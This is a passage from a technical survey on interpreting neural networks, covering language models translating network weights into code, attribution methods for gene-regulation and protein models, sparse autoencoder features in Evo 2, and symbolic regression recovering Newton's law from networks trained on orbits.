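In November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues gave language models the weights of a network and asked for the program it runs. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, followed up a report from MIT that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a working network without training it. One such network plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout, and the researchers had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 independently translate it into Python.

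Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The translators could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. They had the game's rules and source code. When Goworek and colleagues withheld everything about the game, both models worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid and still produced programs that matched the network on every board.

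The translations also reproduced the faults of weaker networks. One such network, by Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 1 point at Breakout, and the translated programs matched it in every state tested. A translator that relied on its knowledge of Breakout would have written a program that played better.

However, language models wrote all these networks, and no one trained them. Astra first designed a strategy and then encoded it in the weights. Only 815 of the Breakout network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of its 32 first-layer neurons do anything. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, which makes neurons behave like on/off switches. A network of the same shape that learned the game by trial and error has almost no zero weights, and half of its weights are smaller than 0.08. Translating the written network recovers a program that its author put there, in a form that is easy to translate.

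Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to describe trained networks from their weights alone, without tools, but report no attempt to translate a trained network into code. Astra named the game correctly for all the familiar networks but did less well on three trained on new games. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it identified the nine holes but wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when a separate action whacks it. In another game, it did not identify that a spaceship fires the bullets the player has to dodge.

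Much of what Astra got right is visible in a simple heatmap of the first layer's weights, because each input corresponds to a square on the board and a labelled type of object. The comparison with the written network is unfair because the translators had Python and Astra had no tools here. How much a language model with tools could extract from a trained game network remains untested.

A language model also has prior knowledge of common tasks. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small trained image classifiers, again without tools. It correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. But it also answered CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for a classifier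 of animals.

Ahmed then reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network so that the vehicles no longer had their usual numbers. Claude still found the group of four vehicle outputs from the pattern of weights, but it named them by the standard order and so labeled the airplane output "bird". When Ahmed scrambled the weights to remove any usable pattern, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

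## Gene regulation and proteins: attribution repaired with biological knowledge

Gene regulation is the control of when and how strongly each gene is active. Researchers have no right answer to check an extracted rule against, as they do for modular addition, but biologists know a good deal about the form the rules take. Some have built this knowledge into general-purpose attribution methods. The additions are often small, so researchers can measure how much each one helps.

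DNA is a long string made up of the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins called *transcription factors* bind to it and turn genes up or down. Each transcription factor binds most strongly to a short pattern of letters, called a *motif*. AP-1, for example, binds to TGAGTCA. A motif's effect also depends on the letters around it, which other motifs are nearby and how far away they are.

Networks learn these patterns from laboratory measurements. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* describes BPNet, which takes a stretch of DNA and predicts the measured binding of transcription factors at each letter. Researchers hope such networks have learned the motifs and the rules for combining them, including rules biologists don't yet know.

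The usual way to look for motifs is an *attribution map*, which scores every letter in a sequence and draws each letter at a height that matches its score. A *saliency map* takes the scores from the gradient. *In silico mutagenesis* replaces each letter with each of the three alternatives and records how the prediction changes. A motif should appear as a short run of tall letters, but tall letters often appear elsewhere too, and the same motif can look quite different from one place in the genome to another.

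### Subtracting the average over four letters

A network receives each letter of DNA as four numbers, 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for each of the others. In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) traced some of the noise in attribution maps to this format. The four numbers always add to 1, so training never determines what the network does when they don't.

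To see why this matters, suppose we add the following term to a network's output:

$$c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

For real DNA, the bracket is always zero. The new network makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, and no training or test sequence can tell them apart. Yet all four gradients at that position have risen by $c$, which could be any number. The shared part of the gradients is therefore arbitrary, and Majdandzic and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean. If $G_{l,a}$ is the gradient for letter $a$ at position $l$, then

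$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac14\sum_{b} G_{l,b}$$

Here is an example with a mean of 0.6:

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Corrected gradient | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

If the sequence has a G here, gradient times input gives it a score of 0.6 before the correction and 0 afterwards. The correction removes the impression that G is important in itself, but it doesn't change the differences between letters. Replacing G with A should still raise the output by about 0.3, and replacing G with T should still lower the output by about 0.2.

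Real sequences lie on a plane, and the correction removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to it. The gradient in the example makes an angle of about 73° with the plane. Majdandzic and colleagues found angles above 60° at about 5–15% of the positions in each map, and above 30° at about 20–40%. Larger random starting weights made the problem worse, as expected if training does not change the function off the plane.

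Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences in which they had planted known motifs, training each of four kinds of network 50 times. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the true motifs on three measures of similarity, for plain saliency maps, integrated gradients and two related methods. Maps from networks trained on real data also tended to look cleaner, but this is weaker evidence because some of the published examples were chosen for showing a clear improvement. The researchers recommend always applying the correction, but warn that it does not address other sources of noise.

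The correction uses only the format of the input as prior knowledge and doesn't require knowing what a motif is. The same formula works for RNA and, with 20 amino acids in place of four letters, for proteins. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because it compares only real sequences.

### From attributed stretches to motifs

Even a perfect map describes only one sequence, so a researcher has to combine maps from thousands of sequences to find a motif. Earlier, researchers examined the first layer of the network instead. In a convolutional network, this layer consists of *filters*, which slide along the DNA and respond to short patterns, and researchers drew each filter as if it were a motif. But networks often use several filters to recognise one motif, so the pictures were partial and repetitive. Interpreting individual neurons has the same problem when the network's knowledge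 is spread across many of them.

Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, avoid it by working with the input. An attribution score already combines the contributions of all the neurons, so they look for patterns that recur among the high-scoring stretches of DNA:

1. Score every letter in every sequence. Also estimate the score that each absent letter would have had. With gradient times input, the gradient itself provides this estimate.
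2. Add up the scores in a sliding window and compare the totals with those from shuffled DNA or a fitted noise curve. Keep the stretches that stand out, which are called *seqlets*.
3. If the network predicts several things, group the seqlets by which predictions they raise or lower.
4. Within each group, measure how similar the seqlets are, first by the short patterns they contain and then by their detailed scores.
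5. Cluster the similar seqlets and combine each cluster into a motif.

The fourth step uses most of the biological knowledge. DNA has two strands, and a motif on one strand appears reversed on the other, with A and T swapped and C and G swapped. TF-MoDISco therefore compares seqlets in both directions. Its first comparison also allows for gaps in the pattern. Shrikumar and colleagues call this part "highly specific to DNA sequence" and say it would need to be replaced for other kinds of data.

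They had to change the detailed comparison too, because ordinary correlation gave misleading results. The score profiles $(-1,-1,-2,4,-1,-1,-1)$ and $(0,0,0,4,0,0,0)$ agree at only one of seven positions, but their correlation is 0.98 because the single tall peak dominates. If the second profile instead matches the first at the other six positions and is zero at the peak, the correlation is lower, at 0.87. The replacement measure divides the overlap between two profiles by the total height they cover, which gives 4/11 for the first pair and 7/11 for the second.

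TF-MoDISco doesn't need a list of known motifs, so it can in principle find new ones. Shrikumar and colleagues say that the estimated scores for absent letters improved their results. In their note describing the method, they support it with the argument about shared filters but don't benchmark it against drawing filters.

### SQUID: a small model fitted around one sequence

A direct measurement of what domain knowledge adds comes from Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*. Their method, SQUID, treats the network as if it were a laboratory. Biologists often study a piece of DNA by making many mutated copies and measuring what each one does. SQUID makes 100,000 copies of a sequence on a computer, with a 10% chance of mutation at each letter, and records the network's prediction for every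 copy. It then fits a much simpler model to these predictions:

$$\phi = \theta_0 + \sum_{l,a}\theta_{l,a}\,x_{l,a}, \qquad \hat y = g(\phi)$$

Each letter $a$ at position $l$ contributes a fixed amount $\theta_{l,a}$ to a hidden total, $\phi$, and these amounts form the attribution map. A curve $g$, built from S-shaped pieces, converts the total into a prediction. A third component describes how far the network's actual predictions scatter around the curve, which can vary along the curve.

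The model includes the curve because biological effects saturate. In one example, almost any two mutations in the AP-1 motif reduced the prediction to near its background level, so further mutations could have little effect. Suppose the intact motif gives a prediction of 10, one mutation gives 3 and two give 2. A model that only adds effects would learn −7 for each mutation and predict −4 for both. With a curve, each mutation can lower $\phi$ by the same amount while the prediction levels off. In the AP-1 example, the fitted model with the curve explained 86% of the variance in the network's predictions, compared with 58% for an otherwise similar model without it.

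Seitz and colleagues first tested whether each method produced similar maps of the same motif at different places in the genome. Across three networks and several transcription factors, SQUID's maps were generally more consistent than those from saliency, in silico mutagenesis and two other attribution methods. This test is limited because a method that always produced the same map would score perfectly. SQUID's maps also changed less when a network kept training long after its accuracy had levelled off, which suggests that some of the variation SQUID removes is noise.

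A better test compares the maps with experiments. For 15 stretches of human DNA linked to disease, laboratories had measured the effects of changing single letters. The table shows the average correlation between those measurements and the attribution scores:

| Network | Saliency | In silico mutagenesis | SQUID without the curve | SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.480 |
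| Basenji-32 | 0.273 | 0.358 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.391 |

The fourth column is the most useful because it separates the effect of the biological assumption from that of the rest of the method. For Enformer, fitting a model to 100,000 mutated copies was no better than changing one letter at a time (in silico mutagenesis) until Seitz and colleagues added the curve and its noise model. For the other two networks, these additions accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain over in silico mutagenesis. Liu and Lu's experiment on modular addition did not compare the same method with and without the assumption.

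The gain in correlation is modest, at 0.03 to 0.035. Moving from saliency to in silico mutagenesis helped more, and that requires only using real letters. It is also debatable how far the curve counts as biological knowledge, since many measurements outside biology level off at high or low values, and SQUID learns the curve's shape from the network's predictions. The assumption concerns the form of the answer, not which letters matter.

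In silico mutagenesis gives the network's own predictions, so SQUID's higher correlation means the small model predicted these experiments better than the network it came from. Filtering had a similar but much larger effect on Liu and Lu's networks.

SQUID can also estimate how pairs of letters interact. Ordinary attribution scores miss such interactions, as *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) points out. Leaving out the curve can produce a false finding about these interactions. For one stretch of DNA with three AP-1 sites, the model fitted without the curve had positive interactions of similar size between every pair of sites. When the curve was included, some interactions were positive and others negative. The simpler model could represent saturation only through the interaction terms.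 Pairwise models become hard to fit for sequences longer than about 100 letters, and even the simple version takes much more computation than a gradient.

### Reading protein contacts from a language model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, of 20 kinds. When the chain folds, some residues that are far apart along it end up close together, forming a *contact*. If one residue in a contact changes during evolution, a matching change in the other often keeps the protein working, so the two vary together across related proteins. Biologists have long used this pattern to predict contacts from a table of related sequences.

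*Protein language models* learn from sequences alone. ESM-2, for example, learned to fill in hidden residues and never received a protein structure during that training. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, devised a way to read contacts from such a model without training a probe. They replace each residue $i$ with each amino acid $a$ and record how the model's score for amino acid $b$ changes at every other position $j$:

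$$J_{i,a,j,b} = f_{j,b}(x \text{ with } a \text{ at } i) - f_{j,b}(x)$$

This table is the *categorical Jacobian*. An ordinary Jacobian contains slopes, which describe the effect of very small changes to the input. Small changes worked poorly on ESM-2, and the predicted contacts were most accurate when Zhang and colleagues replaced one amino acid with another.

Turning the table into a map of contacts takes several more steps. The first is to centre the values by subtracting averages, much as in the gradient correction, since only the differences between amino acids are informative. The second is to make the table symmetric. The measured effect of residue 10 on residue 80 may differ from the effect of 80 on 10, but a contact has no direction, so averaging the two removes a difference that can't be part of the answer. The 400 values for each pair of positions then become a single strength:

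$$m_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J_{i,a,j,b}^2}$$

Some positions have high values with almost every other position, for example because they vary a lot in evolution. The last step, called *average product correction*, subtracts the strength one would expect from these general tendencies:

$$m_{ij} - \frac{\big(\sum_{i'} m_{i'j}\big)\big(\sum_{j'} m_{ij'}\big)}{\sum_{i',j'} m_{i'j'}}$$

The same measured strength can be strong evidence of a contact for one pair of positions and no evidence for another, depending on the positions' totals. Suppose all the strengths in a protein add up to 60, and position $j$ has a total of 10. If position $i$ has a total of 12, the expected strength of the pair is $12 \times 10/60 = 2$, and a measured strength of 5 exceeds it by 3. If $i$ has a total of 30, the expected strength is 5, the same as the measured strength.

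Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,431 proteins with known structures. For a protein of length $L$, they took the $L/2$ strongest pairs more than 24 residues apart and counted how many were real contacts. On average, 80% of the pairs picked by the categorical Jacobian were real contacts, compared with 67% for a standard linear model fitted to related sequences and 87% for a supervised predictor built on ESM-2 and trained with known contacts. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results without symmetrising or without background correction, so it is unclear how much of the 80% depends on each.

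Most of the contact information was therefore available without structural labels, though labels did help. Perturbing the input is a general-purpose technique, but the method also draws on biology by looking for symmetric pairs and discounting the background, which earlier work on evolutionary data had already shown to be useful. These choices may not carry over unchanged to RNA models. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* found the categorical Jacobian noisy on those models and proposes another perturbation method with a better signal-to-noise ratio.

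Zhang and colleagues also examined how ESM-2 predicts contacts by hiding all of a protein except two short segments that touch each other, then revealing more residues. Revealing the segments' neighbours was about three times as effective at recovering contacts as revealing the same number of residues at random. For segments fairly close together in the chain, about 16 neighbours on each side were enough to recover half of the contacts. In one protein, ESM-2 missed a contact with 13 neighbours revealed but fully recovered it with 14. This looks more like recognising familiar pairs of segments than working out how a chain folds.

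Errors on shortened proteins support that explanation. One version of human myoglobin lacks two helices, which would expose water-repelling parts of the protein, so it probably can't fold normally. Three structure predictors, including one based on ESM-2, still gave the remaining piece almost the same shape as in the full protein. These predictions are probably wrong, but there are no laboratory structures of the shortened proteins to confirm it.

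### Sparse autoencoders and the labels that name their features

The methods above are all designed to find a particular kind of answer, such as a motif or a pair of residues. A sparse autoencoder assumes only that each activation is a sum of a few features. Since 2024, researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to many protein and genome models, and *PairSAE* (2026) extends them to networks that predict how several molecules fold together. Researchers usually use biological knowledge after training the autoencoder, to work out what the features mean.

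*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) trains an autoencoder on a DNA model and compares its features with known binding sites on human chromosome 14, taken from JASPAR, a public database of motifs. A feature scores well if it is active at most sites of one type and at few other places. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the local shape of proteins, using 10,240 features from each layer of a small version of ESM-2. In both cases, the annotations determine which features a researcher can recognise, because a feature for something unknown would have no label to match.

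*ProtSAE* (2025) uses annotations earlier, while training the autoencoder, to push features towards known biological concepts. This may make the features easier to name, but it gives up the method's main advantage, which is that nobody has to specify the concepts.

Another option is to have a language model name the features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features for a large protein model. GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description of each feature, including 2,984 for small-molecule binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic functions. The complete coverage is a reason for caution, since it is unlikely that every feature has a clear biological meaning. Earlier work on language models found that automated interpretability scores can be as good for random networks as for trained ones.

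The best-known case is Evo 2, a DNA model introduced in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) and trained on 9 trillion letters from all domains of life. An autoencoder trained on its activations produced a feature, number 19,746, that is active on *prophages*, stretches of viral DNA inside the genomes of bacteria. Neither Evo 2 nor the autoencoder was trained with prophage labels. But labels help find the right feature among tens of thousands. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features by how accurately they match known genomic concepts, which requires those concepts to be labelled already.

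An independent benchmark, *LAMBDA*, tested the prophage feature on other genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After a clustering step, it scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while a neural network classifier using Evo 2 scored 0.680. That a single feature learned without labels came fairly close to a classifier is good evidence that Evo 2 represents something about prophages. The uneven results across genomes also show why a feature needs testing on new data. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) selected Evo 2 features and displayed them on the same dataset, and it rightly describes them as candidates that still need independent validation.

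### Evo 2 and the tree of life

Some knowledge may not fit into separate features. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) looked for the evolutionary relationships between more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The researchers gave Evo 2 random pieces of each genome and averaged its activations to get one point per species. They then linked each point to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. These distances rose in line with those between the species on a published evolutionary tree, except at the largest distances.

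The distances could be calculated without the evolutionary tree, but the tree was needed to show that they were meaningful. Goodfire then used the tree directly to find a flat, ten-dimensional space in which distances matched those on the tree even more closely. The correlation was 0.98 for the species used in fitting and about 0.9 for branches of the tree left out. Goodfire notes that sparse autoencoders capture curved structures of this kind poorly and that an unsupervised alternative is still needed.

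It is less clear what Evo 2 has learned. How often combinations of up to four letters occur in a species' genome predicted its position in the ten-dimensional space, with a correlation of about 0.9. Related species tend to have similar frequencies, so Evo 2 could use these to place a species near its relatives without representing an evolutionary tree. Goodfire doesn't report results for an untrained copy of Evo 2, which would be a useful control because averaging even random features over a long sequence would retain some information about letter frequencies.

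Results on proteins give another reason for doubt, because they suggest that a network can predict sequences well without containing a usable tree. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* found that existing protein language models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees, although they were good at predicting hidden residues and contacts. Its own model, trained on 3,000 trees, beat the next best by 13% at reconstructing evolutionary trees. This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, since the models and tasks are different.

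### Do biological tools find only known biology?

A method that assumes motifs will tend to return motifs, and the ones that match a database will be the easiest to believe. This bias comes more from how researchers judge results than from the methods themselves. TF-MoDISco assumes that important patterns are short and recurring and can occur on either strand, but it has no information about which patterns exist. Researchers introduce the bias when they evaluate the output. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024), for instance, compared the motifs found by several methods with JASPAR and kept as relevant only those with support in the literature, so a genuine new motif would count as a mistake.

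At least one new finding has been confirmed by experiment. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, trained BPNet on the binding of four transcription factors in mouse stem cells and used TF-MoDISco to extract the motifs. They found that Nanog, one of the four, prefers sites spaced according to the turns of the DNA helix. They also found that one factor often helps another bind more than it is helped in return, and confirmed this directional effect by editing individual DNA letters in living cells. Seitz and colleagues later applied SQUID to BPNet and found that the interaction between Nanog and another factor, Sox2, strengthens and weakens with the distance between their sites, again in step with the helix. Two methods therefore found a similar periodic pattern in the same network, though only laboratory work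 can show that a pattern holds in cells.

Experiments can also confirm a network's predictions without confirming an explanation of how it makes them. *Off the deep end* reports that DeepSTARR, a network that predicts the activity of regulatory DNA, has helped researchers design artificial sequences with the activity they wanted. That shows the network has learned useful rules, but researchers can search for sequences with high predicted activity without knowing those rules.

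The Nanog result was possible because the method assumed the form of a motif but not its spacing or interactions. The same assumption could make TF-MoDISco miss a faint pattern spread over thousands of letters, even if the network had learned the pattern well and relied on it for its predictions. Such a pattern might not contain any short stretch that scores highly enough to become a seqlet.

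## Planetary orbits: recovering a physical law from a network

Unlike gene regulation, planetary motion follows a law that physicists know exactly. The gravitational force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, a distance $r$ apart, is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered this formula from a network trained on the motions of the solar system. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, could not recover it from a Transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly. The first network had a good deal of physics built into it, and the second had almost none.

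### Searching for a formula

Both groups used symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that also helped turn the Discrete Transformer into a program. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes an open-source program that does this by imitating evolution:

1. Generate a population of short random formulas.
2. Pick a few at random and copy one of the best.
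3. Alter the copy, for example by changing a plus to a times or swapping a part with another formula, and let it replace the oldest formula in the population.
4. Every so often, simplify the formulas and tune the numbers in them.
5. After many rounds, report the most accurate formula of each length.

By default, the length is the number of variables, constants and operators, so $m_1 m_2/(r \times r)$ has a length of 7. Longer formulas can usually fit the data better, so the researcher needs a rule for when the extra length is worthwhile. One common rule scores each formula against the next shorter one:

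$$\text{score} = -\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta\,\text{length}}$$

Suppose the best formulas of length 5, 7 and 11 have errors of 0.8, 0.01 and 0.009. The formula of length 7 scores 2.2 and the longest scores 0.03, so the rule picks the formula of length 7.

The researcher chooses the variables and operators before the search starts, and these choices are a structural prior. A search that has coordinates but not the distance $r$ must first build $r$ from them, which it can do exactly only with a square root or a power. What counts as a simple formula also depends on the field. Cranmer's example is the dilogarithm, which is common in particle physics but very unusual in the study of fluids.

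### Messages that turned out to be forces

The search becomes impractical when there are many variables. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) uses a network to break the problem into smaller ones. In this *graph network*, one sub-network takes each pair of particles and produces a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a second sub-network converts the total into an acceleration. If there are a billion candidate formulas for each sub-network, searching for both at once means searching a billion billion combinations, while searching for them separately means searching only two billion formulas.

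This design resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on a body add up and determine its acceleration, but nothing requires the messages to be forces. Cranmer and colleagues trained the networks on simulations of four or eight particles and varied the messages. The standard network had 100 numbers in each message. A "bottleneck" network had only as many as there were dimensions of space, and a third version had 100 numbers with a penalty on their size. They then took the two or three message numbers that varied most and measured how much of their variance the true force explained:

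| Simulation in two dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Prediction accuracy gave little hint of these differences. On springs, for example, the three networks had errors of 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045.

Cranmer and colleagues explain why short messages work. Let $\phi$ be the second sub-network and $e_1$ and $e_2$ two messages. If the network is right for any number of particles, then, leaving mass aside,

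$$\phi(e_1 + e_2) = \phi(e_1) + \phi(e_2)$$

so $\phi$ must be linear. When a message has as many numbers as the force has components, $\phi$ can be inverted, and the message must be the force in rotated or stretched coordinates. With 100 numbers, most directions in the message can vary without affecting the prediction.

By the same argument, an accurate standard network also contains the force, because $\phi$ is a linear function of all 100 numbers. So its low scores suggest that the force was hard to find among the numbers that varied most, rather than absent from the network.

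For gravity in three dimensions, symbolic regression on one number from the bottleneck network's messages gave

$$\frac{(0.021\,\Delta x - 0.077\,\Delta y)\,m_2}{r^3}$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are differences in position. This is one component of an inverse-square force in rotated coordinates, because $\Delta x/r$ gives only a direction and leaves $1/r^2$. The mass $m_1$ is missing because the network predicts acceleration, and a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration. The researchers had included $r$ among the variables to help the search, and they acknowledge that it did not always succeed.

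They also tried a problem with no known formula, predicting the density of matter around clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe. The extracted formula had an error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. When they withheld the densest fifth of the clumps from training, the network's error on those clumps was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089. The graph network helped find a useful formula that nobody had supplied, although the researchers had assumed it would involve a sum over neighbours.

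### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos and colleagues applied a similar method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They used 30 years of positions from NASA's HORIZONS system for training and three more for validation. HORIZONS calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so the data were cleaner than raw telescope measurements, although the paper describes them as observations.

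The researchers, the network and the symbolic regression each supplied part of the result:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Forces act between pairs of bodies and add up. Acceleration is force divided by mass (Newton's second law). The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite (his third law). Only relative positions matter, and no direction in space is special. |
| Network | How the force depends on the masses and relative positions, and a mass for every body |
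| Symbolic regression | The formula for the force, and a value for $G$ |

Lemos and colleagues also provided more technical help. They used spherical coordinates and the logarithm of distance, which made very large and very small forces easier to learn. For the symbolic regression, they supplied distance as a variable and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

The program tested over 100 million formulas, and Newton's law scored best. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the network, whose orbits drifted after several months. The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. *SymTorch* (2026), a later tool, builds on this kind of replacement by letting the rest of the network keep training to compensate for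 a formula's errors.

The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others. A body's mass has no effect on its own acceleration under gravity, so the data contain almost no information about the mass of a small, isolated moon, and no extraction method could recover that mass from the orbits alone.

Lemos and colleagues say their success depended on prior knowledge, particularly Newton's other laws and spherical symmetry. They did not supply the inverse-square form or the masses, so the network and the regression still had to find a substantial part of the law.

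### A Transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network without this help would learn the law from prediction alone. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of symbols, and the network learned to predict the next symbols in the sequence.

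The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in position on new systems. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than that of a baseline that assumed the planet would stay where it was.

To test for Newtonian mechanics, they devised the *inductive bias probe*. An *inductive bias* is a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow several. Unlike an ordinary probe, this one doesn't read the activations. It tests what the network finds easy to learn next:

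1. Describe each moment of an orbit by its Newtonian *state*, which consists of the masses, relative position and relative velocity.
2. Create 100 small datasets, each with 100 labelled examples. In each dataset, the label is a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. *Fine-tune* a separate copy of the Transformer on each dataset, which means training it further on the new task.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and measure how similar their predictions are for each pair of inputs.
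5. Repeat the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.
6. Check whether the pairs that the oracle treats as similar are also similar for the Transformer.

If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the similarity of two inputs is

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the datasets. A network that generalised from the Newtonian state would give similar predictions for similar states, whatever the labels. The Transformer often gave different predictions for nearly identical states and similar predictions for very different ones.

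### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the Transformer to predict the size of the gravitational force. They drew five samples of 1,000 test points, which they call galaxies, and used symbolic regression to fit the predicted force to the true masses and distance:

| Sample | Formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\big(\sin(1/\sin(r - 0.24)) + 1.45\big) \,/\, (1/r + m_2)$ |
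| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these formulas contains both masses, and three don't contain the distance. Those three each take the cosine of a number between −1 and 1, which is always between 0.54 and 1, so their values vary by less than a factor of two, although the planets' masses alone range over a factor of 10,000. In contrast, the regression recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

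Vafa and colleagues conclude that the Transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the Transformer doesn't follow Newton's law. All five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network, so only the points used in the regression changed. A more cautious interpretation is that no short formula fits the network's predictions well, and the search returns a different poor fit each time.

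The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, but the force is proportional to that mass. The oracle received the masses, whereas the Transformer had to infer them. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another Transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. That Transformer still did poorly on the probe, and its force formula was $m_1/e^r$. The force in this formula weakens with distance, but the formula is still wrong, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

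### Changing the inputs and the context

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave the main reply in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first examined the symbols for position in Vafa and colleagues' published network. These symbols stand for 7,000 bins, and each bin starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. A linear probe of the trained vectors accounted for only 86% of the variance in the true coordinate, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

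Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't compute gravity without an accurate map of space. That may be too strong. This network predicted positions very accurately, so it must represent them well somewhere, perhaps non-linearly or in later layers. Still, in their experiments on a simpler task, doubling the number of bins meant that an equally good map required about 2.2 times as much data.

To fix this, they gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors then built up as it predicted one step after another, and the predicted planet sometimes fell into the sun. Adding random noise to past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the best versions that used bins, but it still didn't represent forces precisely.

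That required a third change, to the number of past positions the network could see. Liu and colleagues probed for the force and for the shape of the orbit's ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes:

| Past positions available | Variance explained: force | Variance explained: ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

They call the network with a long history Keplerian, after the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses, and the one with a short history Newtonian. A standard approximation shows why two positions favour the force. For a planet at position $\vec r_t$, with time steps of $\Delta t$ and units in which $G$ times the sun's mass is 1,

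$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. Given 100 positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to them and extend the orbit along it.

None of these changes includes the inverse-square law, so the assumptions are much weaker than those of Lemos and colleagues. But choosing two positions requires knowing, or guessing, that the law depends only on the present position and velocity. A researcher who went by prediction accuracy would have chosen a longer history, because the networks with longer histories made smaller errors.

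The result is also narrower than Newton's full law. Every orbit had the same sun, so the force depended only on position and the network never had to learn the role of mass. Liu and colleagues did not extract a formula, and they note that a probe can find only what a researcher already knows to look for. They also do not report probing an untrained network for the force or intervening on the force in the trained one. As in Darade and Thorat's digit networks, the network may not use a value that a probe can read.

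### Why an extraction can fail

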